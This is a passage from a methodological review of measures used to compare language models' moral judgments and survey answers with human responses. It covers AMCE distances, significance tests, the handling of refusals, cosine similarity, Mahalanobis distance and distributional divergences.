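Sampling error varies between models. A model that always gives the same verdict has none, so small samples favour decisive models. When people split 95/5, a model that always sides with the majority has a distance of 0.05. A model that perfectly reproduced the public's split would have an average distance of 0.06 when measured from ten answers, and so would appear slightly less human.

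For a Euclidean distance between AMCEs, sampling error adds to the square of the distance. If $\hat D$ is the measured distance, $D$ the true one and $s_j$ the standard error of the model's effect on attribute $j$, then

$$E[\hat D^2]=D^2+\sum_j s_j^2.$$

With 10,000 dilemmas, sampling error adds less than 0.01 to the squared distance, so a true distance of 0.9 would typically be measured as no more than 0.906. Sampling error therefore can't explain the large distances on the Moral Machine. With 300 dilemmas, or 50 for each character attribute, a model that matched the human averages perfectly would still have a measured distance of about 0.3 on those six attributes alone. Researchers can estimate the added error and subtract it, though the corrected squared distance may then be slightly negative.

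Researchers can read a model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers, but some noise remains because the same text can produce slightly different probabilities between runs. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026), which measures distances between pairs of language models, finds that this noise systematically inflates the distance estimates unless researchers correct for it.

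A more common remedy is to publish a range. *Beyond Averages* does this with a bootstrap, which draws 12 promotions at random from the original 12, allowing repeats, and recalculates the distance. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the distances form the range. The range shows how much the score depends on the particular promotions in the survey. It doesn't correct the upward error in the distance, and it can't show how much the score depends on the prompt's wording if every answer came from the same prompt.

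### Testing for a difference

In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) propose replacing the distance with a significance test. They object that researchers choose a distance measure more or less arbitrarily, and that there is no objective standard for what counts as a large distance.

Good evidence supports the objection about measures. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts on a security survey, and got markedly different rankings from Jensen-Shannon divergence and from chi-square distance, which divides each squared gap by the expected share. If people split 98/2 and a model splits 80/20, one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.93, which looks like a close match. If the human shares are used as the expected ones, the study's chi-square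 score, $1/(1+\chi^2)$, is 0.38, because the model gives the rare answer ten times its human share.

Hong and colleagues start from the null hypothesis that people's answers to a question and the model's come from the same distribution. Let $h_j$ be the share of people who choose option $j$, $m_j$ the share of the model's answers that do, and $c_j$ the option's share when both sets are combined. With $n_1$ answers from people and $n_2$ from the model, their main statistic works out as

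$$T_1=\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\sum_{j}\frac{(h_j-m_j)^2}{c_j}.$$

A permutation test checks whether $T_1$ is unusually large. It pools all the answers, randomly splits them into a "human" and a "model" group of the original sizes, recalculates $T_1$, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that produce a value at least as extreme as the real one.

Suppose seven of ten people call an act acceptable, while a model does so in all ten of its answers. $T_1$ is 3.5. If the 20 answers are split at random into two groups of ten, the three "unacceptable" verdicts all end up in the same group 21% of the time. The p-value is 0.21, so the test doesn't reject the hypothesis that the model answers as people do. With 100 answers on each side and the same percentages, the test would reject that hypothesis overwhelmingly.

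They ran the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 498 questions from an American opinion survey, chosen because people disagreed about them. The prompts asked the model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as people from the Northeast. For every group, the test found a significant difference on at least 75% of the questions, compared with the 5% expected by chance if the model matched the group perfectly. The model failed to match more groups on questions that divided people more evenly, and on the most divisive questions it failed for nearly all of them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two sets of cumulative shares, gave similar results.

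Sampling error is unlikely to explain these results, but the original objections still apply to the test. Choosing a test statistic also means choosing how to measure distance, and the 5% threshold is a convention. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also requires the options to have an order, a requirement that Hong and colleagues criticise in Wasserstein distance.

A more serious problem is that a significance test's result depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the difference. With 10,000 answers on each side, a split of 52/48 differs significantly from 50/50 (p = 0.005), though hardly anyone would call such a model unlike people. With only ten on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't detect a difference unless the gap between the cumulative distributions reaches 0.7, so failing to find one is weak evidence of a match. A model that answers by coin toss will also pass on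 any question that divides people evenly, and rightly, because its answers have the same distribution as theirs.

With 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas, a gap of about 0.05 on one character attribute is statistically significant, so practically every model would fail a test of whether it matches the human average. Testing whether a model's effects differ from zero would be more informative. It would identify the models whose answers are indistinguishable from coin tosses, for which a small distance is most misleading.

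### Refusals and invalid answers

All of these calculations assume that the model answered. In 2023, Takemoto dropped unclear replies. This removed about 5% of the replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, almost none from PaLM 2, and a fifth from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, which made a clear choice in 39,836 of 50,000 dilemmas. He left out the 13-billion-parameter version, which would have lost nearly all its replies. The two later studies list each model's rate of valid answers in supplementary tables but don't account for it when they compare distances.

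Discarding replies does no harm if the model would have answered the missing dilemmas in the same way as the others. Often there's no reason to think so. A model might answer only 40 of 100 dilemmas about age and spare the young in 30 of them. Its AMCE is then 0.5, a perfect match with people. But it may have refused every dilemma that involved a child, in which case the score doesn't measure its preferences about children.

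If $v$ is the share of valid answers and $a$ the effect calculated from them, the effect over all the dilemmas could be anywhere between

$$va-(1-v)\quad\text{and}\quad va+(1-v).$$

For the imaginary model, that is between −0.4 and 0.8. For Llama 2, each effect is uncertain by ±0.2, and nine errors of 0.2 would produce a Euclidean distance of 0.6. This is the worst case, but it is more than half the model's published distance of 1.1. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives about 0.15.

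Counting a missing answer as half a vote for each side, as Sauter and Schirmer did for some of theirs, creates a different problem, because refusals can then make a model look human. If the strong answerer refused 53% of dilemmas at random, discarding the refusals would leave its distance at 0.88. Counting them as 50/50 would reduce it to 0.27, the same distance as if it had tossed a coin.

Vida and colleagues excluded five of their twelve models. They counted a session of 13 dilemmas as invalid if a single reply failed, a much stricter standard than Takemoto's. If replies fail independently, a model that gives valid answers 80% of the time will complete only 5 or 6% of its sessions. Falcon 40B, which they excluded, completed 6%. Under this standard, Takemoto would probably have had to exclude the smaller Llama 2. MPT 7B failed 47% of its sessions, but fewer than 5% of its replies may have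 been invalid.

Failure rates also differed by language. Across all the models, 38% of sessions in Arabic were invalid, compared with 1% in English, so the remaining answers over-represent languages with fewer failures. Vida and colleagues repeated the failed sessions, but at a temperature of zero a model will usually fail the same way again.

Missing answers are easier to overlook when researchers read probabilities instead of replies. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), an untuned model gave the valid answers a combined probability close to zero. Total variation is half the sum of the gaps between the human and model shares. The human shares add up to 1, so a model that never gives a valid answer gets 0.5, which is better than the 0.7 it would get by always choosing the answer that 30% of people prefer. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to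 1, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, gives a proper distribution but hides how rarely the model gives a valid answer. Adding "no valid answer" as an extra option fixes this, because a model that never answers then has a total variation of 1.

Even that treats every refusal as an error, though some look more like moral positions. When Vida and colleagues asked Llama 2 to choose, it once replied, "I cannot make decisions that result in harm or death to any living being." Some people might say the same, but we can't tell how many from the Moral Machine, because its visitors could only click on one of the two outcomes.

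## Measures that separate direction, strength and human variation

Dividing a distance by the random baseline makes it easier to judge, but doesn't show what the distance consists of. The strong answerer, which shares people's three priorities but exaggerates them, still scores worse than a coin-tosser. Some researchers therefore measure the direction of preferences separately from their strength, and others take into account how much people differ from each other.

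### Cosine similarity

The effects of a model can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per attribute, and people's effects as another arrow. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{a\cdot h}{|a|\,|h|}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the strong answerer, the dot product is 1.17 and the lengths are 1.58 and 0.79, so the cosine is 0.94. The last column of the table gives the length of each answerer's arrow divided by the length of the people's arrow.

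| Answerer | Distance | Cosine | Same side as people | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | undefined | – | 0 |
| Weakly reversed | 0.86 | −0.99 | 0 of 3 | 0.09 |
| Strong | 0.88 | 0.94 | 3 of 3 | 2.0 |
| Strong, with coin-tossing | 0.27 | 0.94 | 3 of 3 | 0.94 |

The random answerer's vector has zero length, so its cosine is undefined. Mixing coin tosses into the strong answerer's answers doesn't change its cosine, because random answers shorten the vector without changing its direction.

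The squared distance splits exactly into a part that comes from strength and a part that comes from direction:

$$D^2=\big(|a|-|h|\big)^2+2\,|a|\,|h|\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

For the strong answerer the two parts are 0.62 and 0.15, so about four fifths of its squared distance comes from being too decisive.

The same split helps compare real models. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto give figures for GPT-4 and the Claude 3 models on four attributes: species, fitness, gender and relation to the car. GPT-4 has a cosine of about 0.86 and the Claude models about 0.55. Their relative strengths are similar, at 1.8 and 2.0. Strength adds 0.25 to GPT-4's squared distance and 0.44 to the Claude models', while direction adds 0.21 and 0.76. So most of the difference between their squared distances comes from which groups they favour, not how firmly.

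Cosine similarity ignores exaggeration only if every preference is exaggerated by the same factor. GPT-4's preference for females is four times as strong as people's slight preference, but its preference for humans is only about one and a half times as strong as people's, so its preference vector differs from theirs in direction as well as length.

The cosine ignores differences in strength, some of which matter. The strong answerer never spares an old person when it could spare a young one, whereas people do so a quarter of the time. A model with effects a tenth as large as the strong answerer's would have the same cosine but treat young and old almost equally. That difference is large for someone choosing a model to put in a car.

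Cosines are also unreliable when preferences are weak. If a model answers at random, sampling noise still produces small measured effects, so its preference vector is very short and points in an arbitrary direction. With three equally noisy attributes, its cosine with the human vector is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and it exceeds 0.9 5% of the time. With nine such attributes, it exceeds 0.5 about 7% of the time. Researchers should therefore check that the effects differ from zero before calculating a cosine.

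A model with crude preferences can still have a high cosine. If it favoured the same side as people on all nine Moral Machine attributes, with equal strength on each, its cosine would be about 0.83, using the rounded human effects. If it gave equal weight to species and number and none to the other seven attributes, its cosine would be between 0.75 and 0.80, depending on how the human effects are rounded.

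### Sign agreement and rank correlation

A simpler measure is the share of attributes on which a model favours the same side as people:

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[a_jh_j>0\big].$$

GPT-4 favours the same side as most people on five of the six attributes that have figures, and the Claude 3 models do so on two of five. Counting agreements makes reversed preferences easy to see, but it gives every attribute the same weight. Favouring the minority side on intervention, where people split 53 to 47, lowers the count as much as favouring pets over humans. There are also only nine attributes, so a model that favoured a random side on each would agree with people on at least seven about 9% of the time.

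Rank correlation compares the order of the effects instead of their signs. Kendall's $\tau$ takes every pair of attributes and checks if the model and people put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ in opposite orders, out of $N$ pairs,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{N}.$$

A tie adds to $N$ but not to $C$ or $D$. The result runs from −1 to 1.

Kendall's $\tau$ between two sets of AMCEs can depend on an arbitrary choice, the direction in which the researcher codes each attribute. Suppose people's effects for species, age and gender are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The orders are opposite, so $\tau$ is −1. If the researcher reverses the coding of gender to males over females, the gender effects become −0.1 and −0.9. Gender is now last in both lists, and $\tau$ rises to 0.33, although the answers are the same. The cosine is 0.47 under both codings. Takemoto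 reversed the sign of gender between his 2023 and 2026 papers, so this problem could easily arise in practice. Coding every attribute towards the side people favour would at least make results comparable.

Ratings of wrongness avoid the coding problem, because a higher number always means "more wrong". In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated. One describes an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The scale ran from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong").

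He grouped the descriptions by the moral value they violate and averaged the gaps between models and people, keeping the signs. If $s_q$ is a model's rating of description $q$, $\bar h_q$ is the human average and there are $|Q|$ descriptions in the group, the signed gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}(s_q-\bar h_q).$$

Models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people. But they tended to rate violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. The largest gap was on loyalty. A plain distance would not show the direction of these differences.

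Signed gaps can cancel, however. A model that rates one loyalty story a point above the human average and another a point below it has an average gap of zero.

Kirgis also finds that larger and more capable models from almost every company are further from people, the opposite of Takemoto's trend on the Moral Machine. He bases this on a two-dimensional map of the models' ratings, whose horizontal axis mostly reflects loyalty. Nearly all his models are large, so his result may be weak evidence about the small models that give Takemoto's trend much of its slope. Still, it is a reason not to assume that larger models are closer to people on every moral benchmark.

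### Distance scaled by human variation

People don't vary equally in every direction. Norwegians who care a lot about protecting the vulnerable usually care a lot about fairness too. A model that scores high on both resembles many real people, while one that scores high on care and low on fairness resembles few, but Euclidean distance doesn't reflect this difference.

Mahalanobis distance takes this pattern into account. Its square is

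$$d^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $x$ is the list of the model's scores, $\mu$ is the list of human averages and $\Sigma$ is the human covariance matrix, a table of how much each score varies between people and how each pair of scores varies together. Multiplying by its inverse makes a gap cheap in directions where people differ a lot and expensive where they hardly differ.

Andersen and Dichas (2026) chose this measure for that reason in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*. They compared six open models with 1,282 Norwegians from a web panel who had answered 30 questions about five values. Each value has six questions, scored from 1 to 6, so its total can range from 6 to 36. The respondents averaged 26.7 on care, 27.0 on fairness, and between 20.0 and 22.0 on loyalty, authority and purity. Andersen and Dichas calculated the covariance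 matrix from the variation among these respondents.

For two scores, with $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the gaps divided by the human standard deviations and $r$ for the correlation, the formula becomes

$$d^2=\frac{z_1^2-2r\,z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-r^2}.$$

In the Norwegian sample, the standard deviation is 4.2 for care and 3.8 for fairness, and their correlation is 0.61. The table compares two imaginary models.

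| Model | Care | Fairness | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | +5 | +5 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| High on care, low on fairness | +4 | −4 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The second model is closer to the human average by Euclidean distance, but the first is closer by Mahalanobis distance. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about 37% of people are farther from the average than the first model by Mahalanobis distance, and only 8% are farther than the second.

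The covariance also provides a reference point, because the respondents' average $d^2$ is 5 when there are five scores. A model with a $d^2$ below 5 is closer to the centre than respondents are on average. This standard is lenient because a model only has to resemble one possible Norwegian, not reproduce the whole population.

### Attention checks and flat answers

Andersen and Dichas noticed that some models came close to the human averages although their answers hardly depended on the questions. To exclude such models, they used the questionnaire's two control questions, which are meant to catch careless people. A careful reader should rate one question low, which they defined as 3 or less, and the other high, defined as 4 or more. Of the human respondents, 92.2% passed both, so the researchers kept only models with at least a 92.2% chance of doing so. They calculated this chance from the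 probabilities that a model gave to the digits 1 to 6.

Google's Gemma 4 and two Qwen3 models passed, while two models specialised in Norwegian and a small Qwen2.5 model failed. Every pass rate was either below 38% or above 93%, so any threshold between those values would have given the same result. Reversing the scale lowered the smaller Qwen3 model's pass rate from 99% to 30%, which suggests it had been choosing digits by their position rather than their meaning.

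They then told the models to answer as an adult Norwegian randomly selected for a survey. This reduced the squared distance $d^2$ by 44% for Gemma 4, 62% for Qwen3-14B and 77% for Qwen3-8B, so the distances themselves fell by 25%, 38% and 52%.

The published averages, standard deviations and correlations are enough to calculate $d^2$ for hypothetical respondents too. The same calculation gives 5.40 for Gemma 4's scores on the normal scale, close to the 5.42 the paper reports. The table combines the results, from closest to furthest.

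| Answerer | $d^2$ |
|---|---|
| Answers 4 to every question | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 as a Norwegian | 2.05 |
| Qwen3-14B as a Norwegian | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-8B as a Norwegian (normal scale only) | 2.69 |
| Gemma 4 | 3.65 |
| Uniform random answers | 3.8 |
| Average of the respondents' own values | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 |
| Qwen3-8B (normal scale only) | 11.59 |

Answering 4 to every question comes as close to the Norwegian average as the best model does with its persona, and uniform random answers do about as well as Gemma 4 without a persona. Meaningless answers can therefore score well on Mahalanobis distance, as they can on simpler distances, when human averages lie near the middle of a scale, so the attention check has to remove them. Someone who always answered 4 would never pass the check, and random answers would pass 25% of the time.

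The persona's effect is also harder to interpret. The persona contained no scores, but it described the models' moral outlook as "moderate" and typical of Norway. More moderate ratings alone could have brought the models closer to the human averages. An experiment in the same paper makes this plausible. Andersen and Dichas altered Gemma 4's internal activity with a vector intended to push it from loyalty towards betrayal. Instead, all five scores became more alike, and the gap between the highest and lowest fell from 12.6 points to 4.7. Its $d^2$ fell from 5.42 to 1.87, which was lower than with the persona.

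A small $d^2$ also doesn't show that a model's values vary together as people's do. The researchers asked each question in a new conversation, so they couldn't measure how a model's answers depend on each other. Kirgis looked for such links across models instead and found no strong rank correlation between care and fairness, which are closely linked among Norwegians. But he used a different questionnaire and a small sample of 21 closely related models.

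### Differences between cultures

A model can be compared with several human populations instead of one. Ng and Kasneci asked whether models' choices vary between countries as people's do. They turned Moral Machine dilemmas into decisions for a robot that must choose which side to help first. For example, a care robot with one therapy session left must give it to either three people with dementia or one.

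They wrote nine such scenarios, three each about numbers, age and status. Four models answered each scenario 100 times with each of four kinds of prompt for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, in the country's main language, for a total of 57,600 decisions. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare the order of the countries in each model's choices with their order on the Moral Machine, where the preference for larger groups is strongest in the United States, followed by Mexico, China and Japan.

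Suppose a model helps the larger group 95% of the time for the United States, 90% for Mexico, 92% for China and 80% for Japan. Five of the six pairs of countries are in the right order and one is reversed, so $\tau$ is 0.67. A model that helps the larger group every time gets 0, since every pair is tied. A model that helps the larger group 20%, 10%, 5% and 1% of the time gets a perfect 1. It nearly always favours the smaller group, although people in all four countries favour the larger.

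Ng and Kasneci therefore also record which side a model favours and whether it gives the same answer every time. For the human side they use the Moral Machine portal's rescaled scores, and they warn that a score of 0.50 marks the median country and doesn't mean indifference. The warning about indifference is right, but "median" isn't quite. The rescaling is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{AMCE}-\text{lowest AMCE}}{\text{highest AMCE}-\text{lowest AMCE}},$$

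so 0.50 is halfway between the weakest and the strongest country. If three countries had AMCEs of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.60, their scores would be 0, 0.10 and 1, and the median country would be at 0.10.

Across all the comparisons, $\tau$ was only 0.086. Mistral Large reached 0.315, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite were all between −0.06 and 0.07. One reason is that the models' answers varied so little. In 52% of the combinations of model, scenario, prompt and country, all 100 answers were the same. GPT-4o made no distinction between countries in 83% of its results on numbers.

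Models with similar values of $\tau$ can behave in opposite ways. In the English dilemmas about status, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person 3% of the time on average and Gemini 90%.

Adding examples of each country's tendencies to the prompt raised $\tau$ to 0.319, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples lowered it to −0.079. The researchers wrote the examples to match the human results, so the prompt contained part of the answer. They reply that repeating the examples can't fully explain the gain because the effect was uneven. On numbers, the examples made the models follow the human order less often.

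The weakest part of the design is that option A was always the larger, younger or higher-status side. To test for order bias, Ng and Kasneci subtracted 5 or 10 percentage points from every result and found that $\tau$ barely changed. But subtracting the same amount from every country's result doesn't change the countries' order, so the test could hardly have revealed a problem. An order bias that differed between languages could still create or hide differences between countries. $\tau$ also gives small differences the same weight as large ones, although chance could easily reverse the order of two results of 90% and 92% based on 100 answers each.

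### How the choice of divergence changes the result

Measures that compare whole answer distributions also differ in which mistakes they penalise. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* gives Americans' answers to a question about whether the federal government should spend more on education. About 54% call it a top priority, 34% call it important but not a top priority, 8% call it a lower priority and 4% say it should not be done.

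Imagine two models that each say "top priority" only 34% of the time. One gives the missing 20 points to the neighbouring answer, "important but not a top priority". The other gives them to "should not be done". The chi-square divergence of the model's shares $p_k$ from the human shares $q_k$ is

$$\chi^2=\sum_k\frac{(p_k-q_k)^2}{q_k}.$$

The table gives both models' results on four measures. For the two similarity scores, 1 is a perfect match.

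| Measure | 20 points to the next answer | 20 points to "should not be done" |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Chi-square score, $1/(1+\chi^2)$ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Total variation is the same for both models, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is nearly the same. The chi-square score drops sharply for the second model because that model gives a rare answer six times as often as humans do. Its Wasserstein distance is three times as large because the 20 points have moved three steps along the scale instead of one.

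The same contrast helps explain the conflicting rankings in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, which tested how well six models reproduced the answers of 20 cybersecurity practitioners. The models looked close to the practitioners and to each other by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most fitted poorly by the chi-square score. According to the paper, this happened because the models got the general shape of the distribution right but gave too much probability to rare options. Repeated runs of the same model gave nearly identical distributions, so random variation between runs didn't cause the poor fit.

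The questions weren't about morality, but the same contrast could appear on any survey. The two scores differ partly because they use their scales differently. If people split 80 to 20, answering by coin toss gives a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.93 and a chi-square score of 0.64, so a similarity of 0.93 means much weaker agreement than it suggests. Jensen-Shannon similarity isn't always high, though. When the same paper compared models with yearly industry surveys, agreement was low by Jensen-Shannon divergence too.

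Chi-square has its own problem with small samples. If one person out of 20 chooses an option, its human share is 5%. If that person had chosen something else, the share would be zero, and the divergence would be infinite for any model that gave the option some probability.

Reporting two measures helps only if they react to different mistakes. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compare models with surveys about religion and society in 12 Asian countries and territories, using Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance:

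$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k\big(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\big)^2}.$$

In the education example, the Hellinger distance is 0.15 for the first model and 0.23 for the second. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.18 for the first and 0.27 for the second. Both measures place the second model about one and a half times as far away as the first, so agreement between the two measures is weak evidence that a result doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

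Wasserstein distance suits agreement scales because it treats a gap between neighboring options as smaller than a gap between distant ones, but it requires the options to have a real order. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) point out in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that only about 40% of the answer sets in OpinionQA, a widely used collection of American survey questions, have a clear order.

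One question asks whether men or women in high political office are better at being honest, with the options "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference". Suppose a model moves 30% of its answers from "no difference" to "men are better". The distance is 0.6 with the options in that order, but 0.3 with "no difference" in the middle, where it arguably belongs. Total variation is 0.3 in either order, so it is the safer choice when options have no natural order.

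Merzlyakova and her co-authors reported Wasserstein distance, Jensen-Shannon distance and the average of the two on 158 questions about gender. The ranking of models still changed with how they asked the questions. Of three small models, Mistral 7B was closest to human answers when it picked from a list or answered freely, and furthest when it rated its agreement with each option. Gemma 3 12B showed the opposite pattern.

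They attribute part of this to converting ratings into shares. If a model's agreement with four options is 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, dividing each rating by the total gives shares of about 38%, 25%, 21% and 17%. The model clearly favours one option, but the shares are fairly even, so they can look closer to the answers of a divided public whichever measure the researcher uses.

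### Choosing a measure

The table summarises what each measure can detect and what it misses.

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance or RMSE | The total gap between averages | Whether the gap comes from direction or strength |
| Cosine similarity | Whether effects have the same signs and proportions as people's | Even exaggeration; unreliable for faint preferences |
| Relative strength | Preferences stronger or weaker than people's | Which side the model favours |
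| Sign agreement | Reversed preferences | The size and importance of each preference |
| Rank correlation across attributes | A different order of effects | Absolute strength; can change with the coding |
| Signed gap | Whether a model rates something too high or too low | Errors that cancel out |
| Mahalanobis distance | Combinations of scores that are unusual among people | Flat answers near the human average |
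| Kendall's $\tau$ across countries | Whether differences between countries follow the human order | Absolute rates, even when the model favours the wrong side everywhere |
| Total variation | The share of answers that would have to change | How far apart the answers are on a scale |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Overall differences between distributions, even with empty options | The order of options; large relative errors on rare answers have little effect |
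| Chi-square divergence | Too much weight on rare answers | The order of options; unstable when few people chose an answer |
| Wasserstein distance | How far answers have moved along a scale | Has no clear meaning when options have no order |
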